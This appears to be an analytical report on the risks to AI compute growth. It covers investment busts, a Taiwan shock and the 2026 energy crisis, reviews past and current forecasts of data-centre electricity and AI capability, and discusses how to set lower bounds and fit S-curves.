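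The IMF estimates moderate economic damage. *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (IMF, 2026) cites a scenario in which a modest fall in AI shares and tighter credit reduce global growth by 0.4% relative to the IMF's forecast. The IMF's more severe October scenario leaves world output 1.1% lower by 2028 and US output 1.8% lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). 凤凰网 instead reports a cut of up to 1.3 percentage points to global growth in 2028. The two summaries may describe different measures or versions of the scenario. The IMF does not say how likely the October scenario is.

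Some economists are less worried. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judge the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate, although they think the boom can last only if AI companies meet high profit expectations. A Moody's executive cited by 凤凰网 says the largest hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash.

A crash that reduced world output by 1% could halve AI investment, because AI is a small part of the economy. Past investment busts are a better guide to the size of that cut than the fall in world output.

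### Earlier busts

British railway shares began to collapse in the autumn of 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it peaked at about 7% of the country's output. It had fallen by roughly three-quarters by the early 1850s and did not regain its peak for decades. Companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved. Even so, the network grew from about 2,400 miles at the end of 1845 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and passenger numbers roughly doubled.

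US telecommunications companies spent about $118 billion on their networks in 2000 and about $57 billion in 2003, according to the trade group USTelecom. In 2022 they were still spending less than in 2000, even without adjusting for inflation. Internet traffic kept growing throughout the bust. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that US traffic roughly doubled in both 2001 and 2002. Carriers could handle the growth cheaply because they were using only a small share of their fibre, and better optical equipment let each strand carry more.

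World chip sales fell 32% in 2001, from $204 billion to $139 billion, and passed their old peak in 2004. Sun Microsystems, which had sold servers to many internet start-ups, lost about a third of its revenue in a year, partly because failed start-ups were selling nearly new Sun servers cheaply. AI chipmakers could face similar competition from used chips if neoclouds failed.

The 2008 financial crisis did less lasting damage to computing. Quarterly chip sales fell 36% in six months, but annual sales fell only 11% between 2007 and 2009 and reached a new high in 2010. Server shipments fell about 19% in 2009 and passed their 2008 level in 2011.

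The difference probably lies in what caused each downturn. In 2008 the shock came from housing and banking, and companies still needed the computers they had stopped buying. Railways and telecoms had built more than customers would pay for, so investment stayed low after credit returned. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which companies compete for a few dominant positions and larger booms end in deeper busts. It estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, or about three times if demand responds less to price.

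### Where the comparison with AI fails

A glut of AI chips would clear sooner than a glut of fibre. Fibre can last for decades, so the surplus from 2000 held down new construction for years. AI chips last perhaps four to six years, and newer ones do the same work with much less electricity. In the example above, most of the chips that existed when the crash began are gone four years later. A company that still had customers would have to start buying again by then.

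The AI industry also has few idle chips, whereas most of telecom companies' fibre was unused in 2000. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026). CoreWeave said it was largely sold out through 2027, and prices for its older chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter.

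But full use of chips is weaker evidence of lasting demand when investors' money pays for part of that use. AI developers that spend more than they earn are among the largest customers. If they lost their funding, some of the demand would disappear, and chips that look scarce now could become surplus within months. The BIS report warns that shortages can make this worse by encouraging companies to sign long contracts for future capacity.

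AI chips also have fewer other uses than ordinary servers did in 2001. *The AI investment race* finds that this makes forced sales more damaging, because the only likely buyers are other AI companies that are short of money at the same time. Lenders would therefore lose more and might take longer to lend again.

### A blockade or war affecting Taiwan

TSMC makes its AI processors mainly in Taiwan. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that losing all of Taiwan's contract chipmaking for a year would cost electronics companies $490 billion in revenue. Replacing the lost capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10% of world output in its first year, and a blockade about 5%. Either would probably cause a financial crisis as well as a chip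 shortage.

These estimates are in dollars, but they can be roughly converted to compute. Suppose plants outside Taiwan could supply only a tenth of the AI chips the world would otherwise buy. If additions were on course to grow 2.5-fold, from 60 units to 150, a one-year stop in supply from Taiwan would reduce them to 15. The 135 lost units would exceed the existing stock of 100, although the stock would not shrink. The one-tenth share is a guess. TSMC already makes some AI processors in Arizona, and the share will rise as it expands there.

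Recovery would depend on whether the fabs survived. A blockade could stop them without an attack, because Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from imported gas and requires importers to store only about 11 days' supply. After a short blockade, production could restart within months, though the fabs would lose many of the wafers they were processing if the power failed. If a war destroyed the fabs, the shortage would probably last longer than three years, because a leading-edge fab takes four to five years to build. Meanwhile, owners would keep their old chips running, so the stock of chips would stay roughly level.

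### The Middle East energy crisis

The war with Iran that began in late February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most of the Persian Gulf's oil and gas exports. According to the BIS report, the closure removed about 13% of the world's normal crude supply, compared with around 8% in the oil crises of the 1970s. It also cut exports of helium, which chipmakers use for cooling and cleaning. The Middle East supplies about a third of the helium that moves by sea. Some large Asian technology companies said their stocks were enough to avoid immediate production problems.

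In April the IMF warned that a long war could significantly slow AI investment. By October the war had lasted more than seven months and oil was still above $100 a barrel. Yet the IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 3.0% to 3.1%, because AI investment was offsetting the energy shock, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026). South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, 凤凰网 reports, so its factories were still benefiting from the AI boom despite the crisis.

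Slower effects may still come. Attacks cut Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas by 17%, and the BIS report says that full repairs could take up to five years. The repairs need gas turbines, which data-centre developers also want and which already have three-to-five-year order backlogs. Higher energy prices also raise inflation and interest rates, which makes a financial crash more likely. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF's forecast assumes that shipments through the strait resume by March 2027 and that AI demand moderates. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that oil will average about $96 a barrel in 2026 and $87 in 2027.

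### Attacks on data centres

The IEA reports that combatants have targeted data centres in conflict zones. Such attacks can badly hurt one company or region, but AI compute is too spread out for them to change the world total much. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it reached roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Colossus 2 would hold about 3% of that, and the five largest sites together about 10%. Destroying all five would set the world total back about six weeks at that growth rate.

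Replacing the sites would take one to three years, and while memory is scarce, the replacement chips would have to come out of other buyers' supply. The damage to training could be much greater than 10%, because the largest runs tend to use the largest sites.

### A pause of two or three years, or a lasting reset?

The argument that a pause would be short depends on continued demand. Internet traffic kept growing after 2000, chip sales passed their old peak within four years, and AI customers are still waiting for capacity. 凤凰网 reports that Georgieva expects some turbulence even if AI eventually delivers its benefits. She argues that people tend to overestimate a new technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Better chips and algorithms would also make AI cheaper during a slump, so new uses could appear before investment recovered.

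Those who expect a lasting reset can point to railways and telecoms, where spending never returned to its old path. The working paper's estimates suggest a similar result for AI. If companies are investing 1.5 times the efficient level, spending would have to fall by a third to reach it. If they are investing three times that level, it would have to fall by two-thirds. Lenders who have lost money may also refuse to finance chips until there is revenue to pay for them.

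Chip sales partly support both views, because after 2000 they recovered their old level fairly quickly but not their old growth rate. Sales grew about 15% a year from 1990 to 2000, regained their 2000 peak in 2004 and reached $298 billion in 2010. If the earlier growth had continued, they would have reached about $830 billion by then.

AI spending will probably follow the same pattern after a crash. If customers keep finding uses for AI, spending will likely regain its peak within about five years, because chips have short lifetimes. It is much less likely to grow by 70% a year again, because that growth was already approaching the limits of what companies could finance. A crash would therefore bring forward a slowdown that was likely anyway. It would also delay later levels of compute by several years, because companies would have added less capacity after the crash.

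The table gives parameters for scenarios. Recovery times are measured from the peak in spending until spending returns to that level. The last column is a judgement, with the longest recoveries shortened because AI chips wear out faster than rails or fibre.

| Shock | Precedent | Fall in spending | Years to trough | Years to recover | Years to recover, for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | Chips and servers after 2007 | 10–20% | 1–2 | 3 | 2–3 |
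| Technology downturn | World chip sales after 2000 | About 30% | 1 | 4 | 3–5 |
| Bust after overbuilding | US telecoms after 2000 | About 50% | 3 | More than 20 | 5–10 |
| Extreme bust | British railways after 1847 | About 75% | 4–5 | Decades | 10 or more |
| Loss of Taiwan's fabs | None; 2021 industry estimate | Additions fall about 90% | Under 1 | At least 3 | 3–5 |
| Energy shock | Hormuz closure in 2026 | No clear fall so far | None | None | None |

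## How have low scenarios been built, and how have past forecasts fared?

Forecasters usually build low scenarios by taking a central forecast and lowering a few inputs, such as the number of chips sold or the speed of adoption. Published low scenarios mostly leave out crashes and wars, and forecasters rarely say how likely the scenarios are. In the best-known one, the electricity use of the world's data centres levels off at about 700 TWh a year, 44% more than in 2025.

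### The IEA's four cases

That scenario is the Headwinds Case, one of four in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025). The IEA starts with industry forecasts of how many servers manufacturers will ship over the next five years, then estimates how much electricity the servers in use will need. The last column of the table shows the growth each case requires from the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025.

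| Case | Main assumptions | Use in 2035 (TWh) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, and bottlenecks ease | Above 1,700 | 13% |
| Base | Current industry projections and known bottlenecks | About 1,200 | 9% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as Base, with better hardware, software and buildings | About 970 | 7% |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, delays, and no growth in equipment after 2030 | About 700 | 4% |

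Growth is slower than 2025's 17% in all four cases, even Lift-Off, so the range leaves out the possibility that recent growth continues. At 17% a year, data centres would use about 2,330 TWh in 2035.

In the IEA's High Efficiency Case, people use the same amount of AI as in the Base Case, so there is no rebound effect. Electricity use still doubles between 2025 and 2035. It plateaus only in the Headwinds Case, and even there the IEA expects services to keep growing as equipment becomes more efficient.

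### Testing the Headwinds Case

Headwinds depends on four assumptions, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Assumption | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| People and companies adopt AI more slowly than expected | OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months in autumn 2026 | Major providers' users tripled and their revenue rose fivefold in a year |
| Local bottlenecks and tight supply chains delay construction | Memory shortage, grid queues, turbine backlogs and local moratoriums | Compute additions still grow about 2.5-fold a year |
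| Installed equipment stops growing after 2030 | Several banks expect spending to slow sharply in 2028 | No known supply limit would hold equipment level |
| Efficiency offsets heavier use of the equipment | It did so in the 2010s, and chips keep improving | Agents and video need far more energy per query |

The evidence for bottlenecks is strong, but the Base Case already includes most of them. The efficiency assumption is reasonable if equipment stops growing. The result therefore depends mainly on the third assumption, slow adoption, which is close to assuming the result itself. There is little sign of slow adoption yet.

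The 700 TWh level is also hard to reconcile with recent growth. Use rose by 70 TWh, or 17%, in 2025. If it kept growing 17% a year, it would reach 664 TWh in 2027 and 777 TWh in 2028, two years before the amount of equipment is supposed to stop growing. Even if it rose by only 70 TWh a year, it would pass 700 TWh in 2029. To stay within 700 TWh in 2030, use could grow by at most 7.6% a year on average. It grew 12% a year in the five years to 2024, much of which was before the AI boom.

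A rough count of equipment shows what Headwinds would require. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, projects that electricity use will triple at AI-focused data centres by 2030 and grow 40% at conventional ones. Together with the IEA's totals, these growth rates imply that conventional data centres used about 330 TWh in 2025. Suppose companies install 20 GW of AI data centres every year, the amount Goldman Sachs expects for 2026, and replace the equipment after four years. AI capacity would then level off at 80 GW. Running at half of full load, it would use about 350 TWh a year. Adding the 330 TWh for conventional data centres gives a total of 680 TWh.

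Headwinds therefore roughly matches a case in which AI construction never exceeds its 2026 rate and conventional data centres stop growing. If construction levelled off at 35 GW a year, Goldman's forecast for 2027, the total would be about 940 TWh. The half-load assumption is uncertain. If equipment lasted five years, the total at the 2026 rate would rise to about 770 TWh. A crash could still keep use near 700 TWh, but only if it came soon, because companies are already building the sites due to open in 2027.

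### What the 2026 update changed

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) left the Base Case almost unchanged at about 950 TWh in 2030. Investment and planned projects had grown far more than expected, but so had the bottlenecks. Analysts estimated that production of high-bandwidth memory could support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, broadly in line with the Base Case. The IEA therefore moved Lift-Off closer to the Base Case for the next few years, but warned that electricity use could be higher than expected after 2030.

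The Headwinds scenario also stayed at about the same level, but it now separates from the Base Case later, which makes the slowdown more abrupt. If use follows the Base Case's growth of about 14% a year until 2027, it will reach 635 TWh. Under Headwinds, it can then grow only another 10% before growth has to stop.

The IEA's Base Case itself looks low next to recent spending forecasts. It implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion a year. The IEA also reports that leading hyperscalers and neoclouds plan capital spending of $715 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres. Spending in the Base Case therefore barely grows after 2026. Goldman Sachs forecasts $4.2 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure in the three years from 2026 to 2028. Some of that total may go to things the IEA does not count, but if the forecast is even roughly right, the Base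 Case is a low scenario.

### Berkeley Lab's ranges

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith et al., 2024) projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh of electricity in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023. The low end came from setting all uncertain inputs to their lowest values simultaneously, and the high end from setting them all to their highest. The report gave no central estimate or probability.

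The 2026 update by Smith and colleagues adds a central estimate of 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Cutting its forecast of AI chip shipments by 15% lowers the estimate by 10.8%, and shortening the chips' average life from five years to four lowers it by 9.1%. Together, these changes account for nearly all of the 19.6% gap between the central estimate and the low end.

Both changes are weak tests. The market researchers who supply the shipment data have cut their forecasts for 2030 by as much as half between editions, although part of the cut reflects a shift to fewer, more powerful chips. A shorter chip life reduces electricity use only because Smith and colleagues hold purchases constant. Owners whose chips failed early might buy replacements, and in a slump they would probably keep old chips running longer.

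The range also leaves out technological breakthroughs, market downturns, new regulation and grid power shortages, because Smith and colleagues thought estimating their effects would be too speculative. The 521 TWh figure therefore allows for errors in measuring the industry's current plans, but not for changes to those plans. Even at this low end, US use grows 18% a year from 2024.

Forecasters using similar methods can produce ranges that contradict each other. The IEA's 2025 Base Case has US data centres using about 430 TWh in 2030, well below Berkeley Lab's low figure of 521 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to newer data and different assumptions about chip shipments. Headwinds, which has data centres worldwide using 700 TWh, is even harder to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's range. If the United States used 521 TWh of that total, all other countries together would use 179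 TWh, less than the roughly 220 TWh they used in 2024.

### Counting projects and models

EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, counts construction projects instead of chips. The low scenario in its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) assumes that most US data centres now under construction, and 25% of those in advanced planning, will be operating by 2030 and will use about 380 TWh. The high scenario assumes that companies complete everything under construction or in advanced planning, plus 30% of projects in early planning, which would bring the total to about 790 TWh.

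This method suits a forecast for the next few years, since data centres already under construction are better evidence than an adoption curve. Better technology is also unlikely to change the result quickly. EPRI's Tom Wilson points out in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* that a much more efficient server would need to spread very fast to affect demand much by 2028. The method's weak point is the 25%, which is a judgement about how many plans are serious. EPRI's range broadly agrees with Berkeley Lab's, but the two are not fully independent, because companies base their chip orders and building plans on the same expectations.

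Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts that 61 notable models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 in its conservative scenario, 235 in its median scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, developers finish the clusters they are building, and the cost of the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level.

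Epoch AI checked its scenarios against forecasts from 13 of its staff and against the total power that all the training runs would need, two checks that many forecasters skip. The power total was implausibly high in two scenarios, so Epoch AI lowered its cost estimate for the largest cluster in 2030 by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. The conservative scenario's hardware cost already looks low, because Stargate Abilene cost $22 billion to $28 billion. But no known training run has used a whole site of that size, so the scenario could still be right about training.

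Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same quantity with a 90% interval of 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Their main input is annual growth in the compute used for AI. They put this at about 4.1-fold, with a standard deviation of 0.5, by averaging estimates of 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold and giving the first three times the weight of the second.

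That allowance now looks too small. Epoch AI's latest figure for growth in the world's AI compute is 2.6-fold, three standard deviations below the interval's central value. The two measures are not identical, but the gap is large. A stated probability is reliable only if the uncertainty in its inputs is estimated well, and this interval allows for almost no chance of a marked slowdown.

| Low case | Quantity | Horizon | Value | Main assumptions | Stated probability |
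|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, Headwinds | World data-centre electricity | 2035 | About 700 TWh | Slow adoption, no growth in equipment after 2030 | None |
| Shehabi and colleagues, low end | US data-centre electricity | 2028 | 325 TWh | Every input at its lowest value | None |
| Smith and colleagues, low end | US data-centre electricity | 2030 | 521 TWh | 15% fewer AI chips, shorter chip life | None |
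| EPRI, low | US data-centre electricity | 2030 | About 380 TWh | Most current construction and 25% of advanced plans | None |
| Epoch AI, conservative | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2030 | 61 | Cost of largest cluster levels off at $30 billion | None for the scenario |
| Kumar and Manning, low end | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | 45 | Compute grows about 4.1-fold a year | 5% chance of fewer |

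### If compute slows, how much does AI slow?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. They measured those abilities by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

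Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A the quality of algorithms, C the compute used for training and E the compute used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, which describes research, a larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. The equation leaves out researchers, so in this model hiring more of them, or having AI do their work, cannot speed up progress.

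After a while, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, then:

growth rate of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here s is the percentage rise in the time horizon when training compute rises by 1%. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that s was constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Multiplying 0.45 by (1 + 0.95) gives about 0.9, so the time horizon grows nearly as fast as compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

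To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. A single value of s explained about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. Larger models gained slightly less than predicted, and two families are a small sample.

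The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then continues at the rate projected from 2029 to 2030. Compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In this scenario, AI reaches a one-month time horizon with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. With an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

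Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that the old trend would reach at the start of 2029 would be delayed by one year, to 2030, while one that it would reach at the start of 2033 would be delayed by five years, to 2038.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested two of their assumptions. Including human researchers makes little difference, with halved compute growth cutting growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Letting s fall as models get larger matters much more, lengthening the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

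Progress since then has been much faster than this model would suggest. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that public AI systems now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, up from about 3.3-fold before. The model could explain this growth only if research compute grew at least tenfold a year, but OpenAI's total compute has only roughly quadrupled.

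Better algorithms, AI's own contribution to research or the change of tasks may explain the difference. At the new pace, AI would reach a one-month time horizon (about 167 working hours) in the second half of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The model is still a reason to expect slower progress when compute growth slows, but the dates it projects are already outdated.

### Forecasts that were too high

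People have made alarming forecasts of computing's electricity use since the 1990s. In a 1999 Forbes article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted that the internet and personal computers would use about half of US electricity within a decade. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, attributes a similar claim about 2020 to the coal industry. *Feeding the Machine*, by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, reports that computing used only a few per cent of the total by the mid-2000s.

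Mills's 1999 forecast started from an estimate that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, which researchers at Berkeley Lab found was roughly eight times too high. Many people believed the forecast, so the error was costly. Lovins writes that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a much more careful projection in 2007. It estimated that US data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and expected them to use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its recent rate. Jonathan Koomey later estimated that they used 67 to 86 TWh in 2010. Companies had bought fewer servers than expected, partly because of the 2008 financial crisis and partly because virtualisation let them do more with each one. The EPA's scenario for better-run data centres, at about 85 TWh, was much closer to Koomey's estimate.

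In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler forecast that data centres would use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, with a best case of 1,100 and a worst case of 7,900. In the worst case, communication technology, including networks and devices, would use 51% of the world's electricity. They assumed that data traffic would grow rapidly and efficiency would improve slowly. Their best case is not far above the 950 TWh that the IEA now expects for 2030, but newspapers and campaigners mostly repeated the larger numbers.

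The IEA's forecasts have also been quoted selectively. In January 2024 it forecast that data centres and cryptocurrencies would use 620 to 1,050 TWh of electricity in 2026, with a central figure of just over 800 TWh. Many reports quoted only the top of the range, as "more than 1,000 TWh". If data centres' electricity use grew 17% again in 2026, it reached about 570 TWh, and cryptocurrencies may have added about 150 TWh. The total would then be about 720 TWh, a little below the central figure and well within the range.

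### Forecasts that were too low

After a decade of exaggerated forecasts, some experts made forecasts that were too low. In 2016, Berkeley Lab predicted that US data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, only slightly more than the 70 TWh it estimated for 2014. The lab later lowered its 2014 estimate to 58 TWh, but found that use had already passed the forecast by 2018 and reached 176 TWh in 2023. It had correctly described the efficiency gains of the time but had not foreseen AI servers.

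EPRI's 2024 scenarios became outdated even faster. In the lowest one, few people took up AI tools, efficiency improved quickly, and electricity use grew only 3.7% a year to 2030, as S&P Global reported. EPRI started from about 152 TWh in 2023, according to Energy Central, so this scenario implied roughly 196 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab estimates that use had already reached 192 TWh in 2024, the year EPRI published the scenarios.

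Part of that error came from the starting point, since Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2023 was 24 TWh higher than EPRI's. But 3.7% annual growth from the higher figure would still give only about 227 TWh in 2030. EPRI's highest scenario in 2024 reached 403 TWh, and its new lowest scenario reaches 380 TWh. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson et al., 2026) puts the new range about 60% above the old one because companies were developing data centres faster.

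Many recent forecasts of chip production and capital spending were too low, as suppliers and buyers kept raising their plans. By contrast, Berkeley Lab now puts US data center electricity use in 2024 at the bottom of the range it published that year, mainly because manufacturers had shipped fewer AI chips than its data suggested. Its new central estimate for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of its earlier range for 2028.

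| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Computing's share of US electricity around 2009 | About 50% | A few per cent by the mid-2000s |
| EPA, 2007 | US data centres in 2011 | More than 100 TWh | 67–86 TWh in 2010 |
| Andrae and Edler, 2015, worst case | World data centres in 2030 | About 7,900 TWh | 485 TWh in 2025 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | US data centres in 2020 | About 73 TWh | 76 TWh by 2018 |
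| EPRI, 2024, lowest scenario | US data centres in 2030 | About 196 TWh | 192 TWh by 2024 |

### What separated good forecasts from bad ones

Özgün and colleagues blame the exaggerated forecasts on "linear thinking" and on bottom-up methods that extended past growth without allowing enough for efficiency. They are right about efficiency, but their criticism of bottom-up methods is misplaced. Koomey, Masanet and Berkeley Lab exposed the errors using bottom-up methods themselves. They counted servers, estimated how much power each one drew and added up the results. Andrae and Edler's method failed mainly because it tied electricity use to data traffic, which can grow very fast without much more equipment.

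The better forecasters also measured current use carefully. Huber and Mills started with a figure that was several times too high, an error that no later assumption could correct. Even now, estimates of US use in 2023 differ by about 16%, more than the effect of many assumptions that forecasters vary between scenarios.

Short forecasts could use orders and construction already under way. Smith (2025), presenting Berkeley Lab's results in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, says this works for about three or four years and that longer forecasts are much more speculative. But orders don't protect a forecast against a shock, such as the financial crisis that came a year after the EPA's report.

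The forecasts that were too high and those that were too low each extended one recent trend and assumed the other forces would stay as they were. In 1999 and 2015, forecasters extended the growth in use and underestimated efficiency gains, while in 2016 they extended the efficiency gains and missed a new use. Masanet's group did better in 2020 because it treated use and efficiency separately. It correctly warned that the plateau would end once demand outgrew the remaining efficiency gains.

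Lovins applied the lesson of 1999 to AI in May 2025, arguing that AI's effect on US electricity demand was barely visible and that forecasts of rapid growth risked another wave of unneeded power plants. World data-centre electricity use rose 17% that year. The failure of past forecasts was a poor reason to expect low growth in 2025, because manufacturers had already sold millions of AI chips and companies were building the sites to run them. Companies may still build too many power plants, since many proposed data centres will never open.

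## How should a range and its lower bound be set?

Of the published low cases for data-centre electricity and large AI models, only Kumar and Manning's came with a probability. Readers of the others cannot tell how unlikely an outcome below the low case would be.

### What a lower bound can mean

A physical floor is a value the outcome cannot go below. Suppose companies have sold 60 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2026. The total ever sold cannot shrink, so it will be at least 60 million at the end of 2030 even if nobody buys another chip. That bound is safe but almost useless to a planner. If the forecast counts only chips in service, the floor is zero, because with a four-year life all of those chips will have retired by then.

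The 10th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. One outcome below it is little evidence that the bound was wrong, but across many such forecasts, about one outcome in ten should fall below the 10th percentile. If a third do, the forecaster has been setting the lower bounds too high.

Many published low cases, such as the IEA's Headwinds Case, instead describe the lowest outcome for which the forecaster can tell a plausible, coherent story. These stories are easy to discuss, but the bound depends on how much bad luck the forecaster is willing to imagine, and nobody can check afterwards whether it was set correctly.

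A lower bound is most useful for planning when it is a percentile, because only a percentile helps a reader decide how much to pay for protection against an outcome below it.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Climate researchers argued about this in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse-gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. A government deciding how much to spend on flood defences needs the odds of a flood as well as a list of possible floods. If the experts who built the scenarios give no odds, readers will make up their own, and many will treat every scenario as equally likely.

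Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess the most likely one. Emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made, and nobody can rerun history to count how often each path occurs, so on this view assigning a probability presents a guess as a measurement.

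In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that adding detail to a story makes it seem more likely to most readers, although each new detail can only make it less likely. They also argued that a vivid story makes it harder to think of other routes to the same outcome. Headwinds, for example, reaches about 700 TWh through slow adoption and construction delays. A crash, a war over Taiwan or a national ban on data centres could lead to the same figure, so the chance of 700 TWh or less is higher than the chance of Headwinds.

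Schneider's argument is stronger for anything the reader cannot control. A utility has no say over how many chips TSMC makes, so it needs the odds. Grubler and Nakicenovic are right about choices the reader does control. A legislator deciding whether to ban new data centres cannot use a forecast that already includes a 10% chance of the ban. The forecaster should give that legislator one range with the ban and one without. Grubler and Nakicenovic's warning about false precision also applies to AI, where a widely believed forecast of a slowdown could itself make lenders pull back. But if the forecaster leaves out the probability, the reader has to guess it.

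### Why the data cannot locate a plateau

Many kinds of growth follow an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

S(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

S is the quantity at time t, M is the ceiling, α is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the moment when S reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is almost the same as:

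S(t) ≈ M × e^(−αt₀) × e^(αt)

This is exponential growth. The ceiling M and the midpoint t₀ appear only in one combined constant, so a forecaster cannot estimate them separately from early data. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by ln(2)/α gives nearly the same early curve.

The early data reveal little about where growth will level off. For example, two logistic curves can both have an initial growth rate of 2.5-fold a year and pass through 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, even though one has a ceiling of 600 million and the other a ceiling of 6 billion.

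| End of year | Ceiling of 600 million | Ceiling of 6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.5 million | 9.7 million |
| 2025 | 25.5 million | 24.1 million |
| 2026 | 60 million | 60 million |
| 2027 | 130 million | 148 million |
| 2028 | 246 million | 356 million |
| 2030 | 488 million | 1,700 million |

The two scenarios' past values differ by less than 10%. This is far less than the error in the data, since most of Epoch AI's chip estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. By 2030, the scenarios differ by a factor of 3.5.

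Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how uncertain a fitted ceiling is (*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, 1994). Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. AI compute data are not accurate to within 10%, and nobody can tell whether they cover half of the curve's range without already knowing the ceiling.

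Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, explains that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that errors in the data make this worse. To compensate, he fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. A lower bound on compute set with an S-curve is therefore likely to be too low.

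The forecast also depends on which series the curve is fitted to. Modis fitted one curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. For AI chips, a logistic curve fitted to the total ever sold implies that sales eventually fall to zero, while one fitted to annual sales implies that they level off and the total keeps rising. Modis also advises using S-curves only where something that multiplies competes for a limited resource. AI chips compete for memory, power and money, but all three limits rise when companies invest in more supply.

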